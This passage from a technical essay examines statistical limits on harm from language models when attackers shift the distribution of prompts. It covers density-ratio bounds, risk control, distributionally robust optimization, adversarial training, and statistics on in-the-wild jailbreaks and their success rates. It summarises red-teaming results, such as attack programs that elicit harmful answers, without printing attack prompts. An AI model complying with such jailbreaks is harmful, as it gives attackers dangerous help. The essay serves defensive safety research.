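The two figures can also change independently. If ordinary use doubles and the attackers carry on as before, average harm falls from 0.000501 to about 0.000251, but the attackers still get 5,000 harmful answers a day. A low average may therefore reflect heavy ordinary use more than good security. The daily total may be the right thing to limit for insults or bad advice, but for help with a weapon, an attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer matters more.

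Total variation works better for such mixtures than for changes of subject. The distance between P and Q is at most a, so average harm is at most H(P) + a, whatever the attackers send. In the example, that is at most about 10,010 harmful answers a day. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same kind of mixture in robust statistics, where Peter Huber modelled data in the 1960s as coming mostly from the true distribution and partly from an arbitrary one. The limit is useful to someone responsible for total harm, if they can estimate the attackers' share, but it doesn't restrict H(A), the harm available to an attacker.

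### Prompts that ordinary users never send

Some attack prompts may have zero probability under P. If P(x) = 0 and Q(x) > 0, no finite M satisfies Q(x) ≤ M · P(x), and the chi-square and KL divergences are infinite too. A better inequality could not solve the problem, because H(P) multiplies h(x) by zero. Only total variation still gives a finite limit, by counting all traffic on new prompts as potentially harmful.

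In a large enough population, somebody might type any given prompt, so perhaps no prompt has a probability of exactly zero. The density ratio is then finite, but too large to be useful. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. If every ordinary user typed 20 random tokens, any particular string would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an attacker who sent only that string would make it 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The KL divergence would be about 230 nats, and 13.8 nats is already enough to defeat a model that fails on one prompt in a million.

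Developers also have to estimate H(P) from a sample, so even moderate shifts require many tests. If n random prompts produce no harmful answer, the developer can be 95% confident that H(P) is below about 3/n. To keep harm under 0.001 for every shift with a density ratio up to M, H(P) has to be below 0.001/M, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 · M tests without a failure. That is 300,000 tests for M = 100, and 3 billion for the attacker who makes a prompt a million times as likely.

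### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) turns such bounds into a procedure for choosing a system prompt, the fixed instructions that a chatbot receives before each user's message. The procedure keeps only the candidate prompts that, with high confidence, stay under a chosen limit on harm, and then picks the most helpful of those. The usual practice had been to pick the prompt with the best average score on some test queries.

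The software runs each candidate on the test queries and gives every answer a loss between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. It then calculates upper bounds on all quantiles of the loss that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds also give a bound on CVaR.

In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries, using Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. They required, with 95% confidence, that 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. With the most helpful system prompt, which failed this requirement, the model answered a question about sabotaging a roller coaster. With the system prompt that their procedure selected, it refused. But the requirement sets no limit on the toxicity of the other 7.5% of answers, and an attacker can try to elicit those.

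The guarantee depends on test queries being independent samples from the deployment distribution, and it can fail without any attacker if they aren't. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers a question only when the model is confident enough, with a threshold chosen to keep the error rate under 10%. A new template that asked the model to reason before answering raised the error rate to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold using a few hundred labelled examples with that template lowered it to 6.7%. This repair is easy when developers change the template themselves and can collect new examples, but harder when attackers change the prompts without telling them.

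Zollo and colleagues also extended their method to shifted prompts. The developer needs scored queries from the old distribution and unscored ones from the new distribution. The method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its output to estimate the density ratio w(x) for each old query, with a margin of error. It then keeps each old query with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest estimated ratio. The remaining queries resemble a sample from the new distribution, so the method applies its usual calculation to them, with a correction for errors in w(x).

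Each step depends on information about the shift. The new queries must be a fair sample of what will arrive, and any given query must be as likely to produce a harmful answer as before. The ratio also needs a finite cap, b, and a larger cap leaves less data because only about one in b of the old queries remains. With b = 100, 40,000 scored queries shrink to about 400. A query that never appeared in the old data cannot appear among the remaining ones.

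The correction for errors in w(x) also matters most in the tail. If e is the widest margin of error, the correction lowers the estimated share of answers below any given loss by e/(1 − e). A margin of 0.05 therefore leaves slightly more than the worst 5% of answers with no useful limit, however many queries the developer scores.

The test of this extension used a large collection of prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The target was the median toxicity of the answers:

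| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Limit calculated from ordinary queries | 0.00078 |
| Limit after correcting for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on the attack prompts | 0.00083 |

The measured value slightly exceeded the uncorrected limit but stayed below the corrected one, which was nearly 19 times the measured value. The experiment shows that the correction can work on a realistic change of prompts. It is weak evidence about security, though, because the median could be 0.00083 even if almost half of the answers were highly toxic. Zollo and colleagues also note that a true adversarial distribution "would not be adversarial if it was easily anticipated". They see no clear way to give a useful bound when the shift is arbitrary and there are no data from it.

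### Guarantees for shifted prompts since 2023

Some later methods sample from the attacks directly. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, study filters in which a language model decides whether to block an input or an answer. They limit the share of attacks that the filter lets through (the missed-attack rate), so adding harmless traffic does not lower the figure. One of their two procedures generates a fixed set of candidate instructions for the filter and then tests them on new data. The other also uses the test results to generate better instructions, with restrictions that keep the statistics valid.

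For each instruction that passed, the missed-attack rate on fresh examples was within the limit. The adaptive procedure found an acceptable instruction in all 12 settings for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in the text a model reads. The fixed set failed in four of them. But the limits were 10%, 20% or 30%, far above one in a thousand. The guarantee also holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test examples. Jawad and colleagues warn that a new mix of attacks can invalidate it and that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. In an experiment outside the guarantee, they let an attacker make up to 100 attempts on each example, and the strictest filter missed no more than 7%.

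*BEAVER* (2025), a method for checking language models, also lets the user specify a distribution of attack prompts. From 300 independent samples per task, it calculates confidence limits on the share of that distribution that is risky. In a privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence. This result is informative because it establishes a minimum level of risk. A low figure would have been less informative, since it would apply only to the attacks in the chosen distribution.

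Another approach sets a maximum distance between the two distributions instead of using samples from Q. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) gives limits of this kind for systems that look up documents before answering. It measures the shift by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no prompts in common. The limit rises with the distance and with the standard deviation of the losses, much like the chi-square bound, and includes an allowance for sampling error.

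In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the limit remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. If ordinary traffic otherwise stays the same, new prompts make up nearly 8% of the total at that distance, so traffic that includes a small group of attackers can fall within it. An attacker who sends only the one-in-a-million prompt is at a distance of 0.9995. The experiments provide little evidence about attacks, because the shifts came from reweighting existing examples and the loss measured how far an answer differed from a reference text. Distributionally robust optimization goes further and uses such a limit to choose the model.

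A cap on the density ratio may not be enough information if a system also has to remain useful. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider question-answering systems that may decline to answer. They want to guarantee both a maximum error rate among the answers and a minimum share of questions answered, even after a shift.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only the cap, no amount of data is enough to match what is possible with the exact ratios. The simple bound M · H(P) still holds, since it needs only the cap, but it may be very loose. To do better, the developer has to make further assumptions, such as that the ratio is constant within each of several groups of prompts defined in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure with exact ratios could give both guarantees in 583, and the one with estimated ratios in only 8. Neither gave a false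 guarantee. In a test on a real shift, from one public set of reading questions to another based on news articles, the procedure could not certify anything.

Instead of predicting the shift, a system can adjust as it goes. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study a rule that sets an upper limit on the risk score of each answer before seeing the score. A violation occurs when the score turns out higher than the limit. After each answer, the rule updates its working level by

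new level = old level + γ · (α − v),

where α is the target rate of violations, γ is the step size, and v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. A lower level leads to more cautious limits. The level can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ, because beyond 0 and 1 the rule sets limits so extreme that the next update moves the level back. Adding up all the updates then shows that after T answers the violation rate differs from α by at most

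(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (T · γ).

This holds for any sequence of prompts, including one that an attacker designed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the violation rate after 10,000 answers is within 0.0091 of 10%. But that still allows 91 violations beyond the expected 1,000, and they could all come from one attacker. The rule also becomes less strict after periods with few violations, so a low rate early on can offset a high rate later.

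Opoku and Banahene also tried giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one, but this didn't consistently improve on simpler versions. Their separate bound for a single prompt depends on how much the risk distribution differs between that prompt and earlier ones, which the method doesn't estimate. The updating rule also needs the risk score of every answer, so it can react to a harmful answer only after the attacker has received it.

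## How does distributionally robust optimization deal with changed prompts?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) allows for a shift in the prompts while the model is still in training. Training becomes a game against an imaginary opponent, who looks at the model and picks the distribution in the ambiguity set U on which it does worst:

min over models, max over Q in U of H(Q).

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later researchers mostly defined U as the set of every distribution within some radius r of a reference distribution, usually the collected data. When r = 0, DRO is the same as ordinary training.

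Since a model that refuses everything would win this game, developers need the constrained form:

maximize J_R subject to H(Q) ≤ ε for every Q in U,

where J_R is still the average reward in ordinary use. A Lagrange multiplier turns this into

min over models, max over λ ≥ 0 and Q in U of { −J_R + λ · (H(Q) − ε) }.

This resembles the training problem in Safe RLHF, except that the opponent now chooses the prompts on which harm is measured.

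Searching through every distribution in U would be impossible, but for most common sets, a dual formula gives the same worst-case average with a search over a single number. The formulas also show what each set penalizes, which varies considerably from set to set.

### Sets that reweight known prompts

The simplest set caps the density ratio at 1/s. Its worst average is CVaR over the worst share s, as mentioned earlier, and the proof is short. For any cut-off c and any Q in the set,

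H(Q) = c + Σ Q(x) · (h(x) − c)
≤ c + Σ Q(x) · max(0, h(x) − c)
≤ c + (1/s) · Σ P(x) · max(0, h(x) − c).

The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second uses the cap Q(x) ≤ P(x)/s. The last line doesn't depend on Q, so for any c it is an upper bound on the harm under every Q in the set. Minimizing this bound over c gives the CVaR formula.

The opponent can also reach this limit. It goes through the prompts from most to least harmful, giving each one 1/s times its usual probability until the total reaches 1. The last prompt included may get less, and the remaining prompts get zero. Let c be the harm probability of the last prompt included. Every prompt with a harm probability above c is at the cap, and every prompt with one below c has probability zero, so both inequalities become equalities. Training against this opponent therefore means training only on the worst share s of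 the prompts.

With a chi-square set of radius r, the opponent can raise the average to at most H(P) + √(r · V), where V is the variance of h(x) under P. This is the chi-square bound on a known shift, and it is usually exact. As Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, show for a general loss, the opponent attains it whenever

1 + √r · (h(x) − H(P)) / √V ≥ 0 for every prompt x.

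The left side is the factor by which the opponent multiplies each prompt's probability, so the condition only rules out negative probabilities. Chi-square DRO thus amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the standard deviation of harm. If the condition fails, the exact worst case is

min over c of { c + √(1 + r) · √(average of max(0, h(x) − c)²) },

which is the CVaR formula with squares in it.

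For a KL set, the dual is

min over t > 0 of (1/t) · [r + ln(average of e^(t·h(x)))],

with the average again over P. The opponent multiplies the probability of each prompt by a factor proportional to e^(t·h(x)). At t = 5, for instance, a prompt that always yields a harmful answer gains a factor of about 148 over one that never does.

None of these three sets can include prompts that the reference distribution lacks, because any such prompt makes the density ratio infinite. In practice, the reference distribution is the training data, so the opponent can only reweight prompts that the developer already has. Kuhn and colleagues also describe sets that measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from Q to P, and these can include new prompts. In a set of radius r, new prompts can make up at most 1 − e^(−r) of the distribution, or 9.5% when r is 0.1. No finite radius covers an attacker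 who sends only new prompts.

### How the radius affects a rare failure

Take again the model with one bad prompt in a million. The opponent will move as much probability as possible to that prompt. How much is possible depends heavily on the type of set:

| Radius r | Worst average harm, total variation | Chi-square | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
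| 0.1 | 10% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A KL radius of 0.1 nats raises the worst-case harm to about 12,000 times its ordinary level. To keep the worst case under a limit of 0.001, the developer would need a KL radius below about 0.006 nats. That is too small to include even the harmless growth in homework questions from 10% to 20% of traffic, which has a KL divergence of 0.044 nats. A chi-square set can include the homework shift and still satisfy the limit. No set that satisfies the limit can include the distribution of an attacker who sends only the bad prompt, because the harm under that distribution is 100%.

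The developer could instead keep the radius and make the model safer. Kuhn and colleagues cite Hu and Hong's result that a KL-robust limit on the probability of failure is equivalent to an ordinary limit at a stricter level. If each prompt either always or never leads to harm, a limit of 0.001 at a radius of 0.1 nats requires H(P) to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷, which is too low to verify by testing.

The equivalence also means that when failures are all-or-nothing, the worst case over such a set depends only on H(P) and rises with it. The model with the lowest ordinary average therefore also has the lowest worst case, so DRO sets a stricter safety requirement without changing which model is best. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) mention a similar earlier finding for classifiers in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, namely that robust training with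 a divergence set produced the same classifiers as minimizing the average error. Reweighting is more useful when harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It then strongly favours a model whose harm is spread evenly over all prompts, like the second model in the earlier example.

### Sets that can include new prompts

A total variation set allows the opponent to move a share r of the traffic anywhere. The best move is to take it from the safest prompts and put it all on the most harmful one, so the worst average is

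r · (highest h(x)) + (1 − r) · CVaR(1 − r).

Kuhn and colleagues report this combination for the restricted version of the set, which excludes new prompts. Without the restriction, the highest h(x) is the maximum over every possible text, so the formula includes a weaker form of the constraint on every prompt. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, for example, no prompt may have a harm probability above 0.01. This would give some protection against attackers, but the developer can only check it by finding the worst prompt.

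A set can also be built from named groups, such as coding questions, medical questions and known jailbreaks. If group g has distribution P_g, the set contains every mixture of these distributions. An average over a mixture can't exceed the highest group average, so the worst case is the largest H(P_g). The constraint therefore becomes a separate limit for each group, and each group gets its own multiplier in training. Jin and colleagues describe group-robust preference optimization, a method by Ramesh and colleagues that improves the worst group's results in this way when the data have group labels.

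Unlike the other sets, a set built from groups has no radius, so one group may grow to 100% of the traffic and the set still covers it. If known jailbreaks form their own group, a low average over that group protects against attackers who send only those jailbreaks, as long as they pick them at random. An attacker who knows which prompt in the group works best can still do much better than the group average. A new type of attack lies outside the set unless somebody adds examples of it.

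A Wasserstein set, or optimal transport set, depends on a distance d(x, x′) between any two prompts. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two distributions to piles of dirt. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, if moving a unit of dirt costs as much as the distance it travels. New prompts are allowed, but the opponent has to pay for the distance to them. The dual is

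min over t ≥ 0 of { t · r + average over x of [max over x′ of (h(x′) − t · d(x, x′))] },

where t acts as the price of movement. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the opponent can add no more than L · r to the average harm.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright study the case in which each point is either a success or a failure. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure. The worst failure rate is then

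min over t > 0 of { t · r + average of max(0, 1 − t · D(x)) },

and the opponent achieves it by moving the points closest to failure first. Suppose distance is the number of changed words, 1% of ordinary prompts are 2 words away from a jailbreak, and the other 99% are 20 words away. With a radius of one word per prompt on average, the opponent spends 0.02 on the nearby 1% and the remaining 0.98 on the rest, where it converts another 4.9%. The worst failure rate is 5.9%, although the model may not fail on a single ordinary prompt.

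Training can improve this figure only by moving failures further from ordinary prompts. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, among classifiers with the fewest errors, a small radius favours the one with the widest margin, meaning the distance from a failure to the nearest correctly classified point. At a larger radius, training maximizes the average distance to failure over the points closest to failure. This average is again a CVaR, this time of distances.

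### Adversarial training and the distance between texts

In adversarial training, the developer searches for a harmful variant of each training example within a fixed distance and trains the model to handle it. The dual for Wasserstein sets contains the same search, in the maximum over x′. The main difference is that adversarial training limits how far each prompt may move, while a Wasserstein set limits only the average distance. If every prompt moves by at most r, the average distance is also at most r, so a guarantee over the Wasserstein set also covers adversarial training at the same distance. Ho-Nguyen and Wright see no comparably strong link for divergence sets, which ignore how similar two prompts are.

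The guarantee relies on finding the true maximum. If the search misses the worst variant near a prompt, the calculated worst case is too low, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model meets the limit. For images, a program can search by using the gradient of the loss to adjust pixel values. Text consists of separate tokens with no intermediate values, and the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of tokens changed.

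Choosing a distance is harder still. If distance is the number of changed characters, "how to" and "how not to" are close together, while a request and its translation are far apart. Distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text, may reflect meaning better. But they depend on the model that produced the embeddings, and a point near a prompt's embedding may not correspond to any text that a person could type. An attack can also contain a string of nonsense, which is far from ordinary prompts by either measure but easy for a program to produce. A developer would like a distance that reflects the attacker's effort, but no simple comparison of two texts provides one.

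The usual statistical justification for the radius r doesn't help much either. In the tutorial by Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, r covers estimation error, the gap between the collected sample and the distribution it came from. This gap typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where N is the number of samples and m is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Halving it therefore takes 2^m times as many samples, or about 10³⁰ times as many for 100 dimensions. Attackers cause a different problem, because the gap between ordinary users' prompts and attackers' prompts doesn't shrink with more data about ordinary users.

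The following table compares the six sets:

| Ambiguity set | Worst average harm | Can it contain prompts absent from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio up to 1/s | CVaR over the worst share s | No |
| Chi-square up to r | H(P) + √(r · V), or less | No |
| KL up to r | min over t of (1/t) · [r + ln(average of e^(t·h))] | No |
| Total variation up to r | r · (highest h) + (1 − r) · CVaR(1 − r) | Yes, unless the developer excludes them |
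| Mixtures of named groups | Highest group average | Only if they belong to a group's distribution |
| Wasserstein up to r | A search around each prompt, with a price on distance | Yes, at a cost that rises with distance |

### Reweighting in training from human feedback

Most applications of DRO to language models use the min-max idea for the reward or for the loss from human comparisons, and do not limit harm under a worst-case Q. A typical example is *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025), which aims to keep models good at their tasks when the prompts differ from the training data.

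They make both main stages of RLHF robust. To train the reward model, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of human comparisons at random.
2. Calculate the current reward model's loss on each comparison.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible, within a total variation distance ρ of equal weights.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the weighted loss.

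In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, for example, the weights of the two easiest comparisons fall to zero, and the weight of the hardest rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The second stage trains the language model in the same way. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm gives more weight to those with the lowest reward after subtracting the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mandal and colleagues also adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. A total variation set can in theory include new prompts, but this algorithm only reweights the examples in each batch.

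The proofs assume that the reward and, up to a normalizing term, the log-probabilities of answers are linear functions of fixed features. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/e² steps, with about 1/e² comparisons in each, to come within a small error e of the best robust reward model. The proof for the language model also assumes that every prompt has probability at least ν in the training distribution. The required batch size grows with 1/ν², so a one-in-a-million prompt contributes a factor of 10¹². Real reward models and language models are not linear, and in the experiments Mandal and colleagues replaced the algorithm from the language-model proof with a reweighted version of PPO, a standard method for RLHF.

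They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which the model has to identify the better of two answers. The figures are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
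| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Robust, ρ = 1 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

Reasoning improved by nearly 5 points at a radius of ρ = 0.2, but safety didn't improve at any radius. At ρ = 1, each update depends on the single hardest comparison in the batch, and the model did no better than chance on safety. Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the very wide range of shifts that a large radius covers. Mislabelled comparisons may also contribute, since they tend to have a high loss and so get extra weight.

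The language models showed a similar pattern. With one run per setting, the safety score on RewardBench was between 38.5 and 41.2 after robust PPO, depending on ρ, and 40.0 after standard PPO. Robust DPO did better on unfamiliar data in general. Its accuracy on comparisons from MT-Bench, another public benchmark, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. All these tests used natural shifts from one public dataset to another, and none involved an attacker. They are reasonable evidence that mild reweighting helps with unfamiliar tasks, but not that it works as a defence against attacks.

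Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply DRO to a simpler training method called REBEL. For each prompt, the current model gives two answers. Training then fits the new model so that

(1/η) · [ln(new/old probability of answer 1) − ln(new/old probability of answer 2)]

is as close as possible to the difference between the two answers' rewards, where η is a step size. This is ordinary regression on squared errors, and the robust version minimizes the worst average error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square set. The Wasserstein set leads to a penalty on gradients, the KL set to new weights for the examples, and the chi-square set to a search over one number.

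Sahu and Wells prove that, with d features and n examples, the squared error in the model's parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Training without DRO has the same rate, so robustness need not require much more data. The proof again assumes linear rewards and log-linear models, and the data must cover all the features well. In the experiments, the method outperformed earlier robust and non-robust methods when the mix of human preferences changed, for instance when users weighted several goals differently than in training. This shift is also natural, and it concerns what people want from an answer more than which prompts they send. The theorem shows that training finds the right parameters for a chosen ambiguity set, but it doesn't establish whether that set includes any attacks.

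Jin and colleagues apply DRO within answers instead of across prompts. Their software cuts each answer into up to eight pieces, at points where the model was unsure of the next token, and gives more weight to the pieces with the highest training loss. It uses either the exact KL dual or the chi-square penalty on the standard deviation. This is meant to focus training on the step where a long chain of reasoning goes wrong.

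They compared both versions with the same training method without DRO. For Llama3-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Without DRO | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

Training took about 16% longer. The largest gain was on the arithmetic test, which is the closest of the four to the training data, and one of the smallest was on the test that changed the language. The improvement may therefore come as much from better training in general as from robustness. Each figure also comes from a single run. These shifts were also natural ones, and none of the tests used harmful requests. Jin and colleagues list the lack of guarantees against adversarial failures as one of the method's limitations.

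The best result for safety comes from *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which compares several methods, including Dr.DPO, an existing variant of DPO that uses DRO to cope with unreliable human comparisons. The models were all trained on one safety dataset and tested on prompts from others. On HarmBench, an automated judge classified 41% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers as unsafe after standard DPO and 2% after Dr.DPO. A second judge classified 28.5% and 0% as unsafe.

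The effect is large but difficult to attribute to DRO. Another method, rDPO, which corrects for comparisons with flipped labels without an ambiguity set, reached 6% and 1.5% on the same test. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the new training. The comparison measured only how safe the answers were, so refusing more harmless requests would not have made a model's results worse.

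Yang and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the data is only part of the problem. Their method applies the min-max idea to the model, looking for the small change in safety-related parameters that would do the most damage and training the model to remain safe under that change. On SaladBench, another set of harmful requests, a version that also uses a reward model gave unsafe answers 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Dr.DPO. However, the method protects against small changes in the parameters, and an attacker who can only send prompts doesn't change them.

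### Adversarial training on generated prompts

Adversarial training addresses attacks more directly, but it usually starts from a small, fixed set of harmful requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why a model may resist an elaborate attack string but answer the same request in another language or tense. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set surrounds too few prompts, and widening it around each one doesn't cover the prompts that were left out.

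Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models can only continue a text from left to right, whereas a diffusion model can fill in any missing part. Given a harmful answer, it can therefore propose prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, and trained on the resulting 1,600. For each prompt x, the algorithm also searches for a small change δ to the embeddings that makes the model most likely to comply. Training then minimizes

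average of { max over δ of [ln p(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln p(refusal | x + δ)] } + λ · KL,

where the last term keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to what they were before.

A theorem supports the use of generated prompts. If, for a typical harmful answer, the total variation distance between the generated prompts and the real ones is at most e, and the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, then the average losses over the two distributions differ by at most 2 · M · e. For a loss between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.001 requires e below 0.0005, and e is hard to measure. The theorem also concerns prompts that lead to harmful answers in natural language use, which an attacker has no reason to imitate.

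Unlike the tests of reweighting, the main experiment used attacks. Five existing attack programs tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. They ranged from asking the plain question repeatedly to optimizing a string of tokens. One of them generates prompts with a diffusion model, as DAT does. The figures show the share of requests for which an attack succeeded:

| Model | Training | Diffusion attack | Any of the five |
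|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 98% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | Embedding changes only | 88% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT, the best earlier method | 77% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Embedding changes only | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18% or less | 18% |

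Against DAT on Qwen2.5-14B, the diffusion attack succeeded for 14% of the requests.

The results for embedding changes show how hard it is to choose a distance between texts. On Llama3-8B, training on these changes alone cut the success rate of optimized token strings from 39% to 4%, but the diffusion attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Most of the diffusion prompts evidently lay outside the neighbourhoods that the training covered. Training on generated prompts alone had the opposite weakness, and an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

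DAT's advantage is greatest against the attack that most resembles its own training data. Against optimized token strings on Llama3-8B, it did slightly worse than MixAT, with an attack success rate of 8% compared with 4%. None of the five attacks was designed to defeat DAT, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often than 36% or 18% of the time. Even those rates are 360 and 180 times a limit of one in a thousand. DAT also made Llama3-8B less helpful to ordinary users, lowering its helpfulness score on XSTest from 0.66 to 0.46.

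The choice of training prompts made a large difference. Hu and colleagues repeated the training with the 16 least effective generated prompts for each request instead of the 16 most effective. At equal helpfulness, the model resisted the diffusion attack for 39% of the requests instead of 78%. Training with a single effective prompt per request raised this to 46%. DAT does not fix the size of the neighbourhood around each prompt. Hu and colleagues set no maximum for δ and limited only the number of search steps, so there is no stated ambiguity set U for which a developer could promise that H(Q) ≤ ε.

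## How far do real attackers move the prompts?

An ambiguity set protects against attackers only if it contains the distributions they produce, so a developer choosing one needs to know how far attackers depart from ordinary use. The earlier formula for a mixture of ordinary users and attackers has three relevant quantities: a, the attackers' share of the traffic; the distance between P and A, the distribution of the attackers' prompts, which measures how unusual those prompts are; and H(A), which measures how often the attacks succeed. None of these determines the others. For example, a rare attack may read like ordinary English and still work almost every time.

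### How common attacks are

There seems to be no public figure for a, though attacks certainly happen. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use the company's models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. But no number of such cases would show what share of the traffic they made up.

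The share of jailbreaks in a large collection of prompts is not *a*, though the two are easy to confuse. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online and identified 1,405 of them, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets, with more than 2.2 million conversations in total, and labelled 5% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts.

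The 9.3% depends on the sources Shen and colleagues searched, which included forums devoted to jailbreaks. It also counts each shared prompt once, no matter how many people used it. The 5% depends on an automatic score for toxic language, which can count an insult as an attack and miss a polite request for a nerve agent recipe.

Developers have much better data because they can examine their own traffic. But they can count only the attempts they detect, and their safeguards are most likely to miss the attacks that work best. They also have to guess at intent, since the same question about a toxin may come from a student or a poisoner.

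A model's average rate of harm depends on *a*, the share of prompts that come from attackers. If ordinary users cause almost no harm and attacks succeed 99.4% of the time, the model meets a limit of ε = 0.001 only if attackers send less than about one prompt in a thousand. Because the value of *a* is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model meets that limit.

### How different the texts are

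Shen and colleagues' collection covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year, so it is now mainly of historical interest. They took the prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and relied largely on users' own tags to find the jailbreaks. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

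The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of the other prompts, and often combined several techniques. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five of the jailbreaks reached a 95% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

Such a collection leaves out attacks that their inventors kept secret, as well as short or dull prompts that nobody bothered to post, so the typical attack may have been shorter than 555 tokens.

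Creo and colleagues studied whole conversations instead. About 90% came from two large datasets of ordinary chatbot use. Others came from participants in the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, and from a website that encouraged people to post their wildest ChatGPT conversations. Software scored the user's and the model's messages for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both sides scored above 0.5, as a failed one if only the user did, and as normal otherwise.

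For the main analysis, Creo and colleagues drew a more balanced sample of 103,981 conversations. They compared the three groups on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how well the text compresses, and how easily a small language model can predict it. With samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they looked at the size of each difference, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

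δ = (probability that a random text from group 1 has the higher value) − (probability that a random text from group 2 does).

δ is 0 if two groups are alike and 1 or −1 if they don't overlap. The average over all 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three values were further than 0.15 from zero, all for successful jailbreaks compared with normal conversations. The largest, for length, was 0.20, which means that the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs. The other two suggest that the jailbreaks' wording was slightly more repetitive, which may be because longer texts repeat more words.

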